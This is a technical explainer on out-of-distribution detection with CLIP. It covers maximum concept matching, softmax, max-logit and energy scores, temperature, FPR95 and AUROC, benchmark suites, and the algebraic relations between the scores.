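# Maximum concept matching, max-logit and energy scores for out-of-distribution detection with CLIP

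## What does it mean for CLIP to reject an unfamiliar image?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that belong to none of the categories a classifier can assign. An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of classes, so it will label a photograph of something else as one of them unless a further test rejects the image. Usually the test computes a score for each image and rejects those that score too low. Researchers long computed these scores from networks trained on labelled images of the listed classes. CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021, compares images with text, so it can classify images for a new task from the class names alone. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022) proposed maximum concept matching (MCM), which takes the largest softmax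 probability over an image's similarities to those names and rejects the image if that probability is low.

### From captions to class labels

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained two networks together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers, 512 in the B/16 model), and a text encoder turns a phrase into a vector with the same number of entries. Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, measures how well the picture and phrase match. It ranges from −1 to 1 and ignores the vectors' magnitudes.

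CLIP's training was contrastive: each step computed the similarity of every image to every text in a batch of 32,768 image-text pairs, then adjusted both encoders to raise the similarity of the true pairs and lower that of the mismatched ones. The loss depends only on the differences between similarities, so adding the same constant to all of them would leave it unchanged. Pretraining therefore does not determine how high the similarity of a good match must be. Ming and colleagues observe that CLIP's cosine similarities to class names nearly all lie between 0.1 and 0.3, so a detector has to separate familiar from unfamiliar images within that narrow range.

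To classify an image with CLIP, one writes a prompt such as "a photo of a dog" for each of the K classes and passes the prompts through the text encoder. The resulting embeddings serve as class prototypes, which Ming and colleagues call concept vectors. CLIP computes the cosine similarity s_i between the image embedding and the concept vector of each class i, and predicts the class with the largest s_i. A bare class name can be ambiguous. For example, ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, uses "crane" for both the machine and the bird. Radford and colleagues found that the template "A photo of a {label}." raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3% over the bare name, and that averaging the embeddings of 80 templates added another 3.5%. Their best model reached 76.2% on ImageNet, which matched the original ResNet-50 without using any of the 1.28 million labelled ImageNet images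 that ResNet-50 was trained on.

This procedure cannot output "none of these", because some s_i is always the largest. Ming and colleagues give the example of a classifier with no class for trees, which labels a photograph of a tree as a bird.

### In and out are relative to the task

An image is in-distribution (ID) if it shows one of the classes named for the task, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it shows none of them. For a network trained only on those classes, OOD images are roughly the ones unlike anything in the training data. But CLIP's pretraining data can include images similar to those that are OOD for the task, so Ming and colleagues define OOD by the task's class list alone.

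An image can be OOD for a task even if CLIP's pretraining data contained many like it. Radford and colleagues built that data by searching for image-text pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries. The queries included every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia and all the entries of WordNet, the lexical database from which ImageNet takes its categories. If a task lists ten breeds of dog, a photograph of a wolf is OOD, although the pretraining data very probably included many captioned wolves. Conversely, a satellite picture of farmland is ID for a task whose classes are types of land, yet Radford and colleagues found zero-shot CLIP quite weak on satellite images. Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues (2025), in *COOkeD*, call this second situation "zero-shot shift" and complain that evaluations of CLIP-based detectors have mostly avoided it.

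A change of appearance does not make an image OOD either. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, the paper behind a widely used benchmark, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) say that a detector should still accept a blurry dog as a dog. Such a change is usually called covariate shift, while a change that introduces a new class is called semantic shift. Zhang and colleagues also give a more general definition, under which a distribution is OOD if nearly all its probability lies where the reference distribution has almost none. For image classification, however, they too use the list of labels to decide what counts as OOD.

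The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) calls any method "zero-shot" if it uses no ID images, even if it trains on an auxiliary dataset. MCM fits a stricter sense of the term, in which zero-shot detection rejects OOD images using only a frozen model and the ID class names.

### Logits, softmax and temperature

A logit is the raw number that a classifier gives to a class before any conversion into probabilities. For CLIP the logit of class i is s_i/τ, where τ is a positive number called the temperature. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

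p_i = exp(s_i/τ) / [exp(s_1/τ) + … + exp(s_K/τ)]

Suppose a task has the three classes dog, cat and truck, and a photograph of a dog has cosines of 0.27, 0.24 and 0.18 to them. (The numbers are invented, but typical of CLIP in size.) The probabilities depend heavily on τ:

| | dog | cat | truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| cosine similarity s_i | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| probability at τ = 1 | 0.347 | 0.336 | 0.317 |
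| probability at τ = 0.1 | 0.466 | 0.345 | 0.189 |
| probability at τ = 0.01 | 0.952 | 0.047 | 0.0001 |

A high temperature τ flattens the probabilities towards 1/K, and a low one concentrates them on the top class. Changing τ never changes the order of the classes, so it does not affect the predicted label, but it can substantially affect a score that depends on the size of the top probability.

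CLIP comes with a temperature of its own. Radford and colleagues let the training adjust τ, starting from 0.07, and capped it so that the cosines were never multiplied by more than 100. The released models sit at that cap, a factor of 100 or τ = 0.01, which is CLIP's native scale. (Humblot-Renaux and colleagues write the same setting as τ = 100, since they multiply by the temperature where Ming and colleagues divide by it.)

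If the same classifier is given a photograph of a tree, the cosines might be 0.19, 0.18 and 0.15, which are all poor matches. At native scale the softmax still assigns 0.721 to "dog", because the probabilities have to sum to one over the three classes. This probability means only that "dog" matches better than "cat" and "truck", not that there is a 72% chance the picture shows a dog.

### Three scores from ordinary classifiers

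Before CLIP, researchers had devised several ways to turn a classifier's logits into an OOD score. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo et al., 2026) traces the three most relevant here to work published in 2017, 2020 and 2022, and notes that with CLIP each needs only the ID class names.

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the highest class probability, which for CLIP is computed at the model's native scale. It is 0.952 for the dog above and 0.721 for the tree. MCM uses the same formula but usually sets the temperature τ to 1.

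The max-logit score skips the softmax and takes the largest cosine, 0.27 against 0.19. Multiplying it by a constant such as 100 does not change how the images rank.

The energy score is τ times the logarithm of the sum of exp(s_i/τ) over the ID classes, which lets every class contribute something. At native scale it gives about 0.270 for the dog and 0.193 for the tree, hardly different from the max-logit score, because the best class dominates the sum. (The sign follows the convention that a higher score means "more in-distribution"; physicists' energy runs the other way.)

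### Thresholds, FPR95 and AUROC

The detector accepts an image if its score is at least a threshold λ and rejects it otherwise. Ming and colleagues set λ so that the detector accepts a high fraction of ID images, typically 95%. Setting λ this way requires a sample of ID images, even though computing the score does not, so a zero-shot detector still needs some data in practice.

FPR95 is the share of OOD images that the detector wrongly accepts at this threshold, so lower is better. Suppose twenty ID images have scores of 31, 42, 47, 55 and sixteen values above 60, and five OOD images have scores of 12, 25, 38, 45 and 58. Accepting 95% of the ID images means accepting nineteen of the twenty, so λ is 42. The OOD images with scores of 45 and 58 also pass, so FPR95 is two out of five, or 40%.

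The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen ID image scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD image, so 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect separation. In the example, the ID image scores higher in 93 of the 20 × 5 = 100 pairs, so the AUROC is 93%.

FPR95 and AUROC can respond quite differently to the same change. If the ID image at 42 scored above 60 instead, λ would rise to 47, the OOD image at 45 would no longer pass, and FPR95 would halve to 20%, but AUROC would rise only from 93% to 95%. FPR95 depends on the scores of the lowest-scoring ID images, so a detector with a respectable AUROC can have a very high FPR95.

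FPR95 also depends on which class counts as positive. Ming and colleagues treat ID images as positive, while Zhang and colleagues and Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, treat OOD images as positive. Switching between these conventions leaves AUROC unchanged, provided the sign of the score is also reversed, but it changes FPR95. With OOD as the positive class, FPR95 is the share of ID images wrongly rejected when the detector catches 95% of the OOD images. For the original twenty-five scores, this gives 20% instead of 40%. FPR95 figures from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same convention.

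### Detectors that needed names for the unknown

The first detectors built on CLIP made up for the missing "none of these" answer by adding more names to the list. Fort and colleagues, whom the 2024 survey credits with proposing zero-shot OOD detection, gave CLIP two groups of labels: the names of the ID classes and the names of the classes to reject. They applied a softmax over both groups and used the total probability of the ID group as the score.

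Their main test used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of 32 × 32-pixel pictures with ten and a hundred classes. Telling them apart is a near-OOD problem, meaning that the OOD classes are semantically close to the ID ones. For example, CIFAR-10 has automobiles and trucks, while CIFAR-100 has buses and pickup trucks. House numbers from street photographs (the SVHN dataset) are far-OOD for either collection. With CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, the ID names alone gave an AUROC of 69.49%, and adding the ten CIFAR-10 names raised it to 94.68%. With the roles exchanged, the gain was smaller, from 89.17% to 94.68%. With CIFAR-100 as ID and the house numbers as OOD, adding the single label "number" raised the AUROC from 93.05% to 99.67%.

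These gains are large, but they depend on giving the detector the names of the outliers in advance. Fort and colleagues had in mind applications where one lacks pictures of the outliers but can name them. Such applications surely exist, but in general one doesn't know what the outliers will be. They also tried to create the outlier names from the ID names by putting "the opposite of" in front of each one. AUROC fell to 61.37% on the harder CIFAR task and 71.89% on the easier one, both well below the results with the plain ID names.

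*Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on the Pre-trained Model CLIP* (Esmaeilpour, Liu and colleagues, 2021) generates the extra names separately for each image. Its method, ZOC, trains a text decoder on captioned photographs to describe an image from its CLIP embedding. ZOC collects the 35 most likely words at each position of the description, adds them to the ID names as candidate labels, and measures how much probability remains on the ID names. It can reject an image even when the candidates don't include the right word. In one example, the ID classes are six from CIFAR-10 and the image shows a boat. The decoder doesn't generate "boat", but ZOC still rejects the image because other generated words fit it better than the six class names do.

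ZOC reached an average AUROC of 91.0% over five small benchmarks. In the same table, CLIP with plain MSP, which used only the ID names, reached 87.3%, within four points of a method that required a trained caption generator. Scoring with ID names alone thus predates MCM. One characteristic failure of ZOC occurred with some pictures of espresso, an ID class. The decoder proposed "coffee", and this candidate drew probability away from the correct name.

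Ming and colleagues also raised this objection, noting that the generated labels may overlap with the ID ones. They added that poor captions degrade detection, that a captioner reliable on any image takes a lot of compute to run, and that the names Fort and colleagues assumed to be known are typically unavailable. When they reimplemented ZOC with a stronger decoder and a filter, MCM still did better on every OOD set they tried with a 20-class ImageNet task. The margin deserves some caution because they reimplemented ZOC themselves, but their objections are reasons to want a simpler score whatever the margin.

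A later method, NegLabel, still uses candidate labels, but it takes them from the WordNet words least similar to the ID names, so it needs neither a caption generator nor advance knowledge of the OOD classes. De la Jara and colleagues found in 2026 that it improved on MCM's FPR95 by 13.1 points with ImageNet as the ID set, but was worse than MCM by 6.8 points with CIFAR-100 and by 38.4 points with MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The words it selected for the other datasets overlapped by about 90% with those it selected for ImageNet. Choosing these words amounts to guessing what the OOD images will look like, and a guess that suits ImageNet can work badly for other datasets.

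### The two ImageNet test suites

Most comparisons of these scores use ImageNet's 1,000 classes as ID and draw the OOD images from one of two collections. Huang and Li assembled the older collection in *MOS* (2021) from four existing datasets, choosing categories that are not among the 1,000. Ming and colleagues adopted it for MCM. The newer collection is part of OpenOOD v1.5. The sizes below for the older collection's datasets come from *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (2021), which used the same selection.

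| Test set | Contents | Older suite | OpenOOD v1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 10,000 photographs from 110 plant classes | yes | far-OOD |
| SUN | 10,000 scenes from 50 classes | yes | no |
| Places | 10,000 scenes from 50 classes | yes | no |
| Textures | 5,640 images of surface patterns in 47 categories | yes | far-OOD |
| OpenImage-O | 17,632 varied photographs, checked by human labellers | no | far-OOD |
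| SSB-hard | 49,000 images from 980 ImageNet-21K categories outside the 1,000 | no | near-OOD |
| NINCO | 5,879 hand-checked images from 64 classes | no | near-OOD |

The older suite has no near-OOD part, and its labels are not fully reliable, since De la Jara and colleagues confirmed that at least one Places image duplicates an ImageNet one. For *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) built NINCO by hand to be free of ImageNet objects. SSB-hard is the hard half of a benchmark whose makers chose classes by their distance from the ImageNet classes in the WordNet hierarchy. Zhang and colleagues also hold back 1,763 OpenImage-O pictures and 5,000 ImageNet pictures for tuning a method's settings, to avoid the earlier habit of tuning on the test images.

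Both suites are still in use. *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) draws on both, and *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) draws on the OpenOOD v1.5 sets.

The labels "near" and "far" mean something slightly different in OpenOOD v1.5 than in the CIFAR experiments. Zhang and colleagues found it hard to say which OOD categories are semantically close to 1,000 varied classes, so they grouped the test sets by how well existing detectors did on them. SSB-hard and NINCO are labeled near-OOD because existing detectors did worse on them. Scores therefore do worse on the near-OOD sets partly because of how the sets were grouped, and it is more informative to compare different scores on the same set.

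## How does maximum concept matching score an image?

MCM reuses what CLIP computes for zero-shot classification and adds two operations, a softmax at τ = 1 and a comparison with a threshold.

### From class names to a decision

Given K class names and an image, the procedure of Ming and colleagues runs as follows.

1. Put each class name into a prompt, such as "this is a photo of a dog".
2. Pass the K prompts through the text encoder and store the resulting concept vectors. This happens once per task, not once per image.
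3. Pass the image through the image encoder.
4. Compute the cosine similarity s_i between the image embedding and each concept vector.
5. Divide each s_i by the temperature τ, normally 1, and apply the softmax.
6. Take the largest of the K softmax values as the score: S = max_i exp(s_i/τ) / [exp(s_1/τ) + … + exp(s_K/τ)].
7. If S ≥ λ, accept the image as ID and return the class with the largest s_i. If S < λ, reject the image as OOD.

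The first four steps are ordinary CLIP classification. With the 1,000 ImageNet classes and the B/16 model, the stored concept vectors form a 1,000 × 512 table, so scoring an image takes one pass through the image encoder and 1,000 dot products. A new task requires a new table and a new choice of λ.

In the invented example with the classes dog, cat and truck, the dog image has cosines of 0.27, 0.24 and 0.18, which give an MCM score of 0.347. The tree image has cosines of 0.19, 0.18 and 0.15, which give a score of 0.339. With λ at 0.343, the detector would correctly accept the first image as a dog and reject the second, but the two scores differ by less than 0.01.

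### Why the scores lie just above 1/K

Such small differences are normal for MCM. To see why, write s_top for the largest cosine and divide the top and bottom of the formula by exp(s_top/τ):

S = 1 / [1 + Σ exp((s_j − s_top)/τ)], where the sum runs over the other K − 1 classes.

No s_j exceeds s_top, so each term in the sum is at most 1, the denominator is at most K, and S is at least 1/K. The upper limit comes from the narrow range of CLIP's cosines. If they all lie between 0.1 and 0.3, no difference exceeds 0.2, and at τ = 1 each term is at least exp(−0.2), or about 0.82. The score then lies between 0.0100 and 0.0122 for 100 classes, and between 0.00100 and 0.00122 for 1,000 classes. An image would reach the upper end only if it matched one class at 0.3 and every other class at 0.1.

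De la Jara and colleagues approximate S in this regime as 1/K + (s_top − s_mean)/(Kτ), where s_mean is the average of the K cosines. They call s_top − s_mean the sharpness. For the dog, the sharpness is 0.04, so S is about 0.333 + 0.013, or 0.347 if we add the terms before rounding.

An MCM score is therefore not the probability that an image is ID. When Ming and colleagues used 100 ImageNet classes as the ID set, the threshold that accepted 95% of the ID images was about 0.011. An image scoring 0.0115 would pass comfortably, but this doesn't mean it has a 1.15% chance of being ID. By the approximation above, an image reaches the 0.011 threshold when its cosine similarity to the best class is roughly 0.1 higher than its average similarity across the classes.

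This also means that a threshold can't be reused between tasks with different numbers of classes. A λ of 0.011 would reject every image in a 1,000-class task, where the highest scores are near 0.0012, while a λ suited to 1,000 classes would accept every image in a 100-class task, where the lowest possible score is 0.01. Even adding a few classes shifts all the scores, so one has to set λ again on ID images.

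### First results with ViT-B/16

Ming and colleagues ran most of their experiments on CLIP with the ViT-B/16 image encoder, a base-sized vision transformer that splits each image into 16 × 16-pixel patches. They used the four OOD sets from the older ImageNet suite throughout and varied the ID classes. Four of the ID sets each cover one subject (car models, cat and dog breeds, dishes, and bird species). The others are ImageNet-1k, which has all 1,000 classes, and three subsets of it. ImageNet-10 mimics the classes of CIFAR-10 with higher-resolution images, ImageNet-20 has 20 classes related to those ten, and ImageNet-100 is a random sample of 100 classes.

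The columns for the OOD sets give FPR95, and all figures except the class counts are percentages.

| ID set | Classes | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | 196 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 99.89 |
| Oxford Pets | 37 | 2.85 | 1.06 | 2.11 | 0.80 | 1.70 | 99.62 |
| Food-101 | 101 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 1.86 | 4.04 | 1.86 | 99.43 |
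| CUB-200 (birds) | 200 | 9.83 | 4.93 | 6.65 | 6.97 | 7.09 | 98.66 |
| ImageNet-10 | 10 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 99.78 |
| ImageNet-20 | 20 | 1.02 | 2.55 | 4.40 | 2.43 | 2.60 | 99.32 |
| ImageNet-100 | 100 | 18.13 | 36.45 | 34.52 | 41.22 | 32.58 | 94.48 |
| ImageNet-1k | 1,000 | 30.91 | 37.59 | 44.69 | 57.77 | 42.74 | 90.77 |

With Stanford Cars as the in-distribution dataset, the detector wrongly accepts fewer than one OOD image in a thousand, while with ImageNet-1k it accepts more than four in ten. Within the ImageNet family, the error grows with the number of classes. But Stanford Cars has a lower error than ImageNet-100 despite having almost twice as many classes, so class count can't fully explain the differences. The variety of the class names probably matters more. The OOD sets contain plants, scenes and surface patterns, and no name of a car model fits these. A list of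 names that covers animals, tools, buildings and landscapes is much more likely to include one that partly fits.

The ImageNet-1k figure has since held up. De la Jara and colleagues obtained 42.7% in 2026 when they checked their own implementation on the same four OOD sets. (They list the published value as 43.9%, about a point higher than the one in the original table.)

Published results for the small datasets agree less closely. Cao, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, report almost identical averages of 0.08% on Stanford Cars, 1.69% on Oxford Pets, 1.86% on Food-101 and 7.10% on CUB-200. But Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Also You Need*, report 0.48%, 6.01%, 2.95% and 13.91% on the same datasets, also with ViT-B/16. Most of the increase on birds and pets comes from the iNaturalist plants,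 where FPR95 rises from 9.83% to 31.48% for the birds and from 2.85% to 19.48% for the pets. The cause is unclear, since Xu and colleagues say they followed the set-up of Cao and colleagues. The detector works well on these tasks in both versions, but a difference of a few points between two methods there means little if the baseline can move by that much.

### Against detectors trained on ImageNet

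Ming and colleagues compared the 42.74% result for ImageNet-1k with two detectors trained on ImageNet's labelled images, the natural comparison in 2022. The first was MOS, which Huang and Li had proposed along with the test suite and built by fine-tuning a large pretrained network called BiT. The second was an ordinary ViT-B classifier, pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k and then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k, following Fort and colleagues. The columns again give FPR95 for each OOD set.

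| Detector | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM, no training | 30.91 | 37.59 | 44.69 | 57.77 | 42.74 | 90.77 |
| MOS | 9.28 | 40.63 | 49.54 | 60.43 | 39.97 | 90.11 |
| Fine-tuned ViT-B | 15.07 | 54.12 | 57.99 | 53.32 | 45.12 | 88.25 |

MCM falls between the two on FPR95 and slightly ahead of both on AUROC. MOS leads MCM on FPR95 only because of the iNaturalist plants. Over the other three sets, MCM averages a lower FPR95, at 46.7% compared with 50.2% for MOS. The overall results are roughly even, which is remarkable given that MCM uses only a list of class names.

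However, the three rows differ in network and pretraining data as well as in score, so the table does not isolate MCM's contribution. Training can still help, since a linear layer trained on CLIP's image features and scored by energy reached 35.92%. CLIP is also less accurate at classification. It assigns the right class to 67.01% of the ImageNet-1k images, against 75.16% for MOS and 81.25% for the fine-tuned ViT-B, so MCM will often correctly accept an ID image that CLIP then mislabels.

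MCM is easier to justify where labelled images are scarce. Ming and colleagues note that CUB-200 has only about 30 training images per class and Stanford Cars about 40. They did fine-tune CLIP on Food-101, which raised its accuracy from 86.3% to 92.5%. Detection hardly changed, with an AUROC of 99.5% for the fine-tuned model's top softmax probability and 99.4% for MCM.

### Harder tests

The OOD images discussed so far were all very different from the specialist ID classes. Ming and colleagues also built a near-OOD test with ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-20, whose classes they selected by distance in WordNet. The ImageNet-10 classes include horse, Swiss mountain dog, bullfrog, warplane and container ship, while the ImageNet-20 classes include zebra, timber wolf, spotted salamander, missile and canoe. Each set serves once as ID and once as OOD.

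Another test of the effect of backgrounds uses the Waterbirds dataset, which consists of birds from CUB-200 pasted onto photographs of land or water, with waterbirds mostly over water and landbirds mostly over land. The OOD images show similar scenes without birds, so a classifier that has learned to rely on the background will accept them as in-distribution. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) introduced this test with networks trained on Waterbirds. Those networks classified 80.7% of the OOD images with a land background as landbirds, and FPR95 was 74.68% with the top softmax probability as the score.

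Each cell below gives FPR95, then AUROC. The second row uses the top softmax probability of a CLIP model fine-tuned on the ID set.

| Detector | ImageNet-10 vs ImageNet-20 (OOD) | ImageNet-20 vs ImageNet-10 (OOD) | Waterbirds vs backgrounds (OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 5.00 / 98.71 | 12.91 / 98.09 | 5.87 / 98.36 |
| Fine-tuned CLIP | 9.38 / 98.31 | 12.51 / 97.70 | 39.57 / 90.99 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 78.32 / 85.60 | 43.03 / 89.94 | 2.21 / 99.55 |

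Related classes make the task harder. With ImageNet-10 as ID, FPR95 rises from 0.33% on the far-OOD sets to 5.00% on ImageNet-20. With ImageNet-20 as ID, it rises from 2.60% to 12.91% on ImageNet-10. MCM still matches or beats the fine-tuned model in both directions, except that its FPR95 is 0.4 points higher when ImageNet-20 is ID. Results in that direction also vary more between papers. Cao and colleagues later reported 17.40% for MCM, and Xu and colleagues 9.05%, whereas their figures with ImageNet-10 as ID were 5.00% and 5.72%. Arguments that depend on a few points of FPR95 with ImageNet-20 as ID are therefore probably unreliable.

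On Waterbirds, the fine-tuned model does far worse than MCM, which is not trained on the Waterbirds images. Ming and colleagues attribute the gap to fine-tuning, which exposes the model to the correlation between bird and background that the test exploits.

Zebras and horses are still rather easy to tell apart, though. Cao and colleagues devised a stricter test by splitting single datasets, with a random half of the classes as ID and the other half as OOD. MCM's FPR95 was then 83.99% on Stanford Cars, 83.58% on CUB-200 and 63.92% on Oxford Pets. A score that ignored the image would get 95%. So MCM wrongly accepts only 0.08% of plants, scenes and textures as cars, but it accepts most cars of an unlisted model. One would expect this from the formula, because if a car's own name is missing from the list, the name of a similar car can score almost as far above the average as the right name would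 have. The first table is therefore little guide to how well MCM rejects unlisted species or models, as opposed to irrelevant pictures.

### Concept vectors against image averages

One can read MCM as a distance method, in which an image is more likely to be ID the closer it lies to one of K prototypes. The prototypes come from text, but they could also come from images. The Mahalanobis score, an established method for ordinary classifiers, takes the second route. It averages the image embeddings of each class to get a mean μ_i, estimates one covariance matrix Σ that all classes share, and measures the distance from an image embedding z to each class as

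(z − μ_i)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_i).

The score is the smallest of these distances with its sign reversed. The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which ID images vary a lot. Unlike MCM, the method needs ID images to estimate the means and Σ. Ming and colleagues note that inverting the covariance matrix can require a lot of computation, and can be inaccurate when there are few samples and many classes.

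With the same CLIP-B image encoder, the Mahalanobis score averaged 73.14% AUROC on ImageNet-1k, compared with 90.77% for MCM. With ImageNet-10 as ID and ImageNet-20 as OOD, the Mahalanobis score trailed MCM by 13.1 points of AUROC. The MCM paper's abstract presents this gap as the advantage of vision-language features over purely visual ones.

On Waterbirds, however, Mahalanobis did better than MCM, with an FPR95 of 2.21% compared with 5.87%. In the 2021 experiments, the Mahalanobis score had an FPR95 of 69.35% on this kind of test, using features from a network trained on Waterbirds. Most of the improvement seems to come from using CLIP's features instead, and with those features the images alone were enough to tell birds from empty backgrounds.

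The comparison is also flawed because the two methods differ in more than the origin of their prototypes. MCM uses cosines, which ignore the length of the embeddings, whereas Ming and colleagues kept the original lengths for the Mahalanobis score because, they argued, a Gaussian distribution does not suit points on a sphere. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) later tested normalisation across a large pool of ImageNet models and found that scaling every feature vector to unit length improved the Mahalanobis score on all of them. The 2022 comparison therefore probably understates what visual features can do, although it is hard to say by how much for CLIP.

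Later results suggest that text prototypes beat image prototypes on ImageNet but not on every ID set. De la Jara and colleagues fitted the Mahalanobis score to unlabelled ID images, using CLIP's own predictions as labels, and for the ID sets below they took the OOD images from the OpenOOD v1.5 collection. On ImageNet-1k, the Mahalanobis score had an FPR95 of 96%, compared with 61% for MCM. The Mahalanobis score did better on the other sets, with 2% against 23% on CUB-200, 0% against 8% on Oxford Pets, and 0% against 98% on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. They explain that the Mahalanobis score works better when the ID images form compact clusters and worse on a collection as broad as ImageNet. The EuroSAT result partly reflects a difference in style, because satellite images look nothing like the photographs used as OOD images.

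### Several prompts per class

Radford and colleagues raised CLIP's accuracy with prompt ensembling, which averages over templates. Prompt ensembling can also improve detection, and it doesn't slow scoring because the averaging is done before any image arrives.

Ming and colleagues tested prompt ensembling on ImageNet-1k with CLIP-L/14, a larger model. They used five templates. One was the plain "A photo of a ⟨label⟩", and the other four described a blurry photo, a large object, a small object, or many objects. Average FPR95 fell from 38.17% with the default prompt to 35.23%, with almost no extra computation. Ensembling also raised classification accuracy by about 2% with CLIP-B and 3% with CLIP-L. The 80 templates that Radford and colleagues had written for ImageNet gave slightly worse detection than these five.

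A single word in the template can also affect detection. *OT-DETECTOR* (2025), which proposes another zero-shot detector for CLIP, compared templates on ImageNet-1k and got its best result with "the nice ⟨label⟩." Adding "complete" to that template improved detection, while adding "cropped" made it noticeably worse, apparently because it brought the text embeddings closer to the OOD images. These effects may not be the same for MCM, whose score uses the similarities differently. Searching for such words is also risky, because choosing a template by its results on the OOD test sets amounts to tuning the detector on the test images.

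## How are the softmax, max-logit and energy scores related, and what does the temperature change?

MSP, MCM, the max-logit score and the energy score all start from the same K cosines, so they can differ only in how they combine those cosines. An exact equation relates the scores at any temperature, and its behaviour at high and low temperatures explains much of how they differ in practice.

Let S_τ be the softmax score and E_τ the energy score at temperature τ. S_1 is then MCM at its usual setting, and S_0.01 is MSP. As before, s_top and s_mean are the largest and the average of an image's K cosines.

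### An exact identity

The softmax score divides exp(s_top/τ) by the sum of all the exp(s_i/τ). Taking the logarithm turns the division into a subtraction:

log S_τ = s_top/τ − log [exp(s_1/τ) + … + exp(s_K/τ)]

Multiplying both sides by τ turns the last term into the energy score:

τ · log S_τ = s_top − E_τ

τ times the logarithm of the softmax score S_τ equals the max-logit score s_top minus the energy score E_τ. This holds for every image and any number of classes, as long as the softmax and the energy use the same τ. Taking a logarithm and multiplying by a positive number don't change the order of the images, so S_τ and s_top − E_τ rank them identically.

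The identity can also be written as E_τ = s_top + τ · log(1/S_τ). The term added to s_top grows as the other classes' cosines get closer to the largest one. It is close to zero when one class has nearly all the probability, and it reaches its maximum of τ · log K when all K cosines are equal. If s_top stays fixed, raising the other cosines therefore raises the energy score, lowers the softmax score and leaves the max-logit score unchanged. So if several images have the same largest cosine, energy and softmax at the same temperature rank them in opposite orders.

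*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (Shijo, Yoshihama et al., 2025) writes out the identity at τ = 1 for ordinary image classifiers and uses it to explain why no score is best for all of them. Among the ImageNet-trained networks tested, softmax had the lowest FPR95 with a ResNet-50d (77.82%, against 80.26% for max-logit and 86.06% for energy). The order was reversed with a MobileNetV3, where energy had 64.33%, max-logit 66.39% and softmax 74.95%. With a Swin Transformer, max-logit (47.94%) was slightly better than energy (48.67%). Competition between classes can therefore indicate an OOD image in one network and an ID image in another, so we can't choose a score for CLIP from the algebra alone.

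### High temperatures separate level from sharpness

At τ = 1 the differences between CLIP's cosines are small compared with the temperature, and both scores simplify. Write each cosine as s_i = s_mean + d_i, so that the K deviations d_i sum to zero. For small x, exp(x) is approximately 1 + x + x²/2. Applying this to each exp(d_i/τ) and adding up makes the linear terms cancel, which leaves

exp(s_1/τ) + … + exp(s_K/τ) ≈ exp(s_mean/τ) · K · [1 + V/(2τ²)]

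where V is the variance of the K cosines. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by τ gives the energy score:

E_τ ≈ τ · log K + s_mean + V/(2τ)

At τ = 1 this is log K + s_mean + V/2, the form that De la Jara and colleagues give. The term log K is the same for every image in a task, and V/2 is at most 0.005, because cosines between 0.1 and 0.3 cannot have a variance above 0.01. Energy at τ = 1 therefore ranks images almost entirely by their average cosine.

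Substituting this into the identity gives the softmax score. The logarithm of S_τ is approximately −log K + (s_top − s_mean)/τ, with a further correction of order 1/τ², and so

S_τ ≈ 1/K + (s_top − s_mean)/(Kτ)

This is the approximation that explained MCM's narrow range of scores, and only the sharpness, s_top − s_mean, varies between images.

Level, the absolute strength of the match, is less precisely defined. De la Jara and colleagues define it as the largest cosine, but they use the average cosine when they discuss energy and when they plot level against sharpness. The two versions differ by the sharpness, s_top − s_mean. If we take the average cosine as the level, MCM depends on sharpness, energy at τ = 1 depends on level, and the max-logit score is the sum of the two.

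The approximations are accurate enough to use. When De la Jara and colleagues ranked images by sharpness instead of MCM, FPR95 changed by less than 0.2 points on all their core benchmarks. They also found that energy closely matched the average cosine.

Softmax completely discards the overall level of the cosines at every temperature τ. Adding a constant c to all K cosines multiplies the softmax's numerator and denominator by exp(c/τ), which cancels, but it raises the max-logit and energy scores by c. So no choice of τ turns the softmax score into the max-logit score, and removing the softmax is a different change from raising or lowering its temperature.

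*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this loss of information with two invented images in a three-class task. One has the logits 0.5596, −0.9808 and −0.9808, and the other has 0.9783, −0.6311 and −0.4976. Their largest logits are far apart, but both images have a top softmax probability of 0.70 because they have nearly the same sharpness (1.027 and 1.028) and differ mainly in their average logit.

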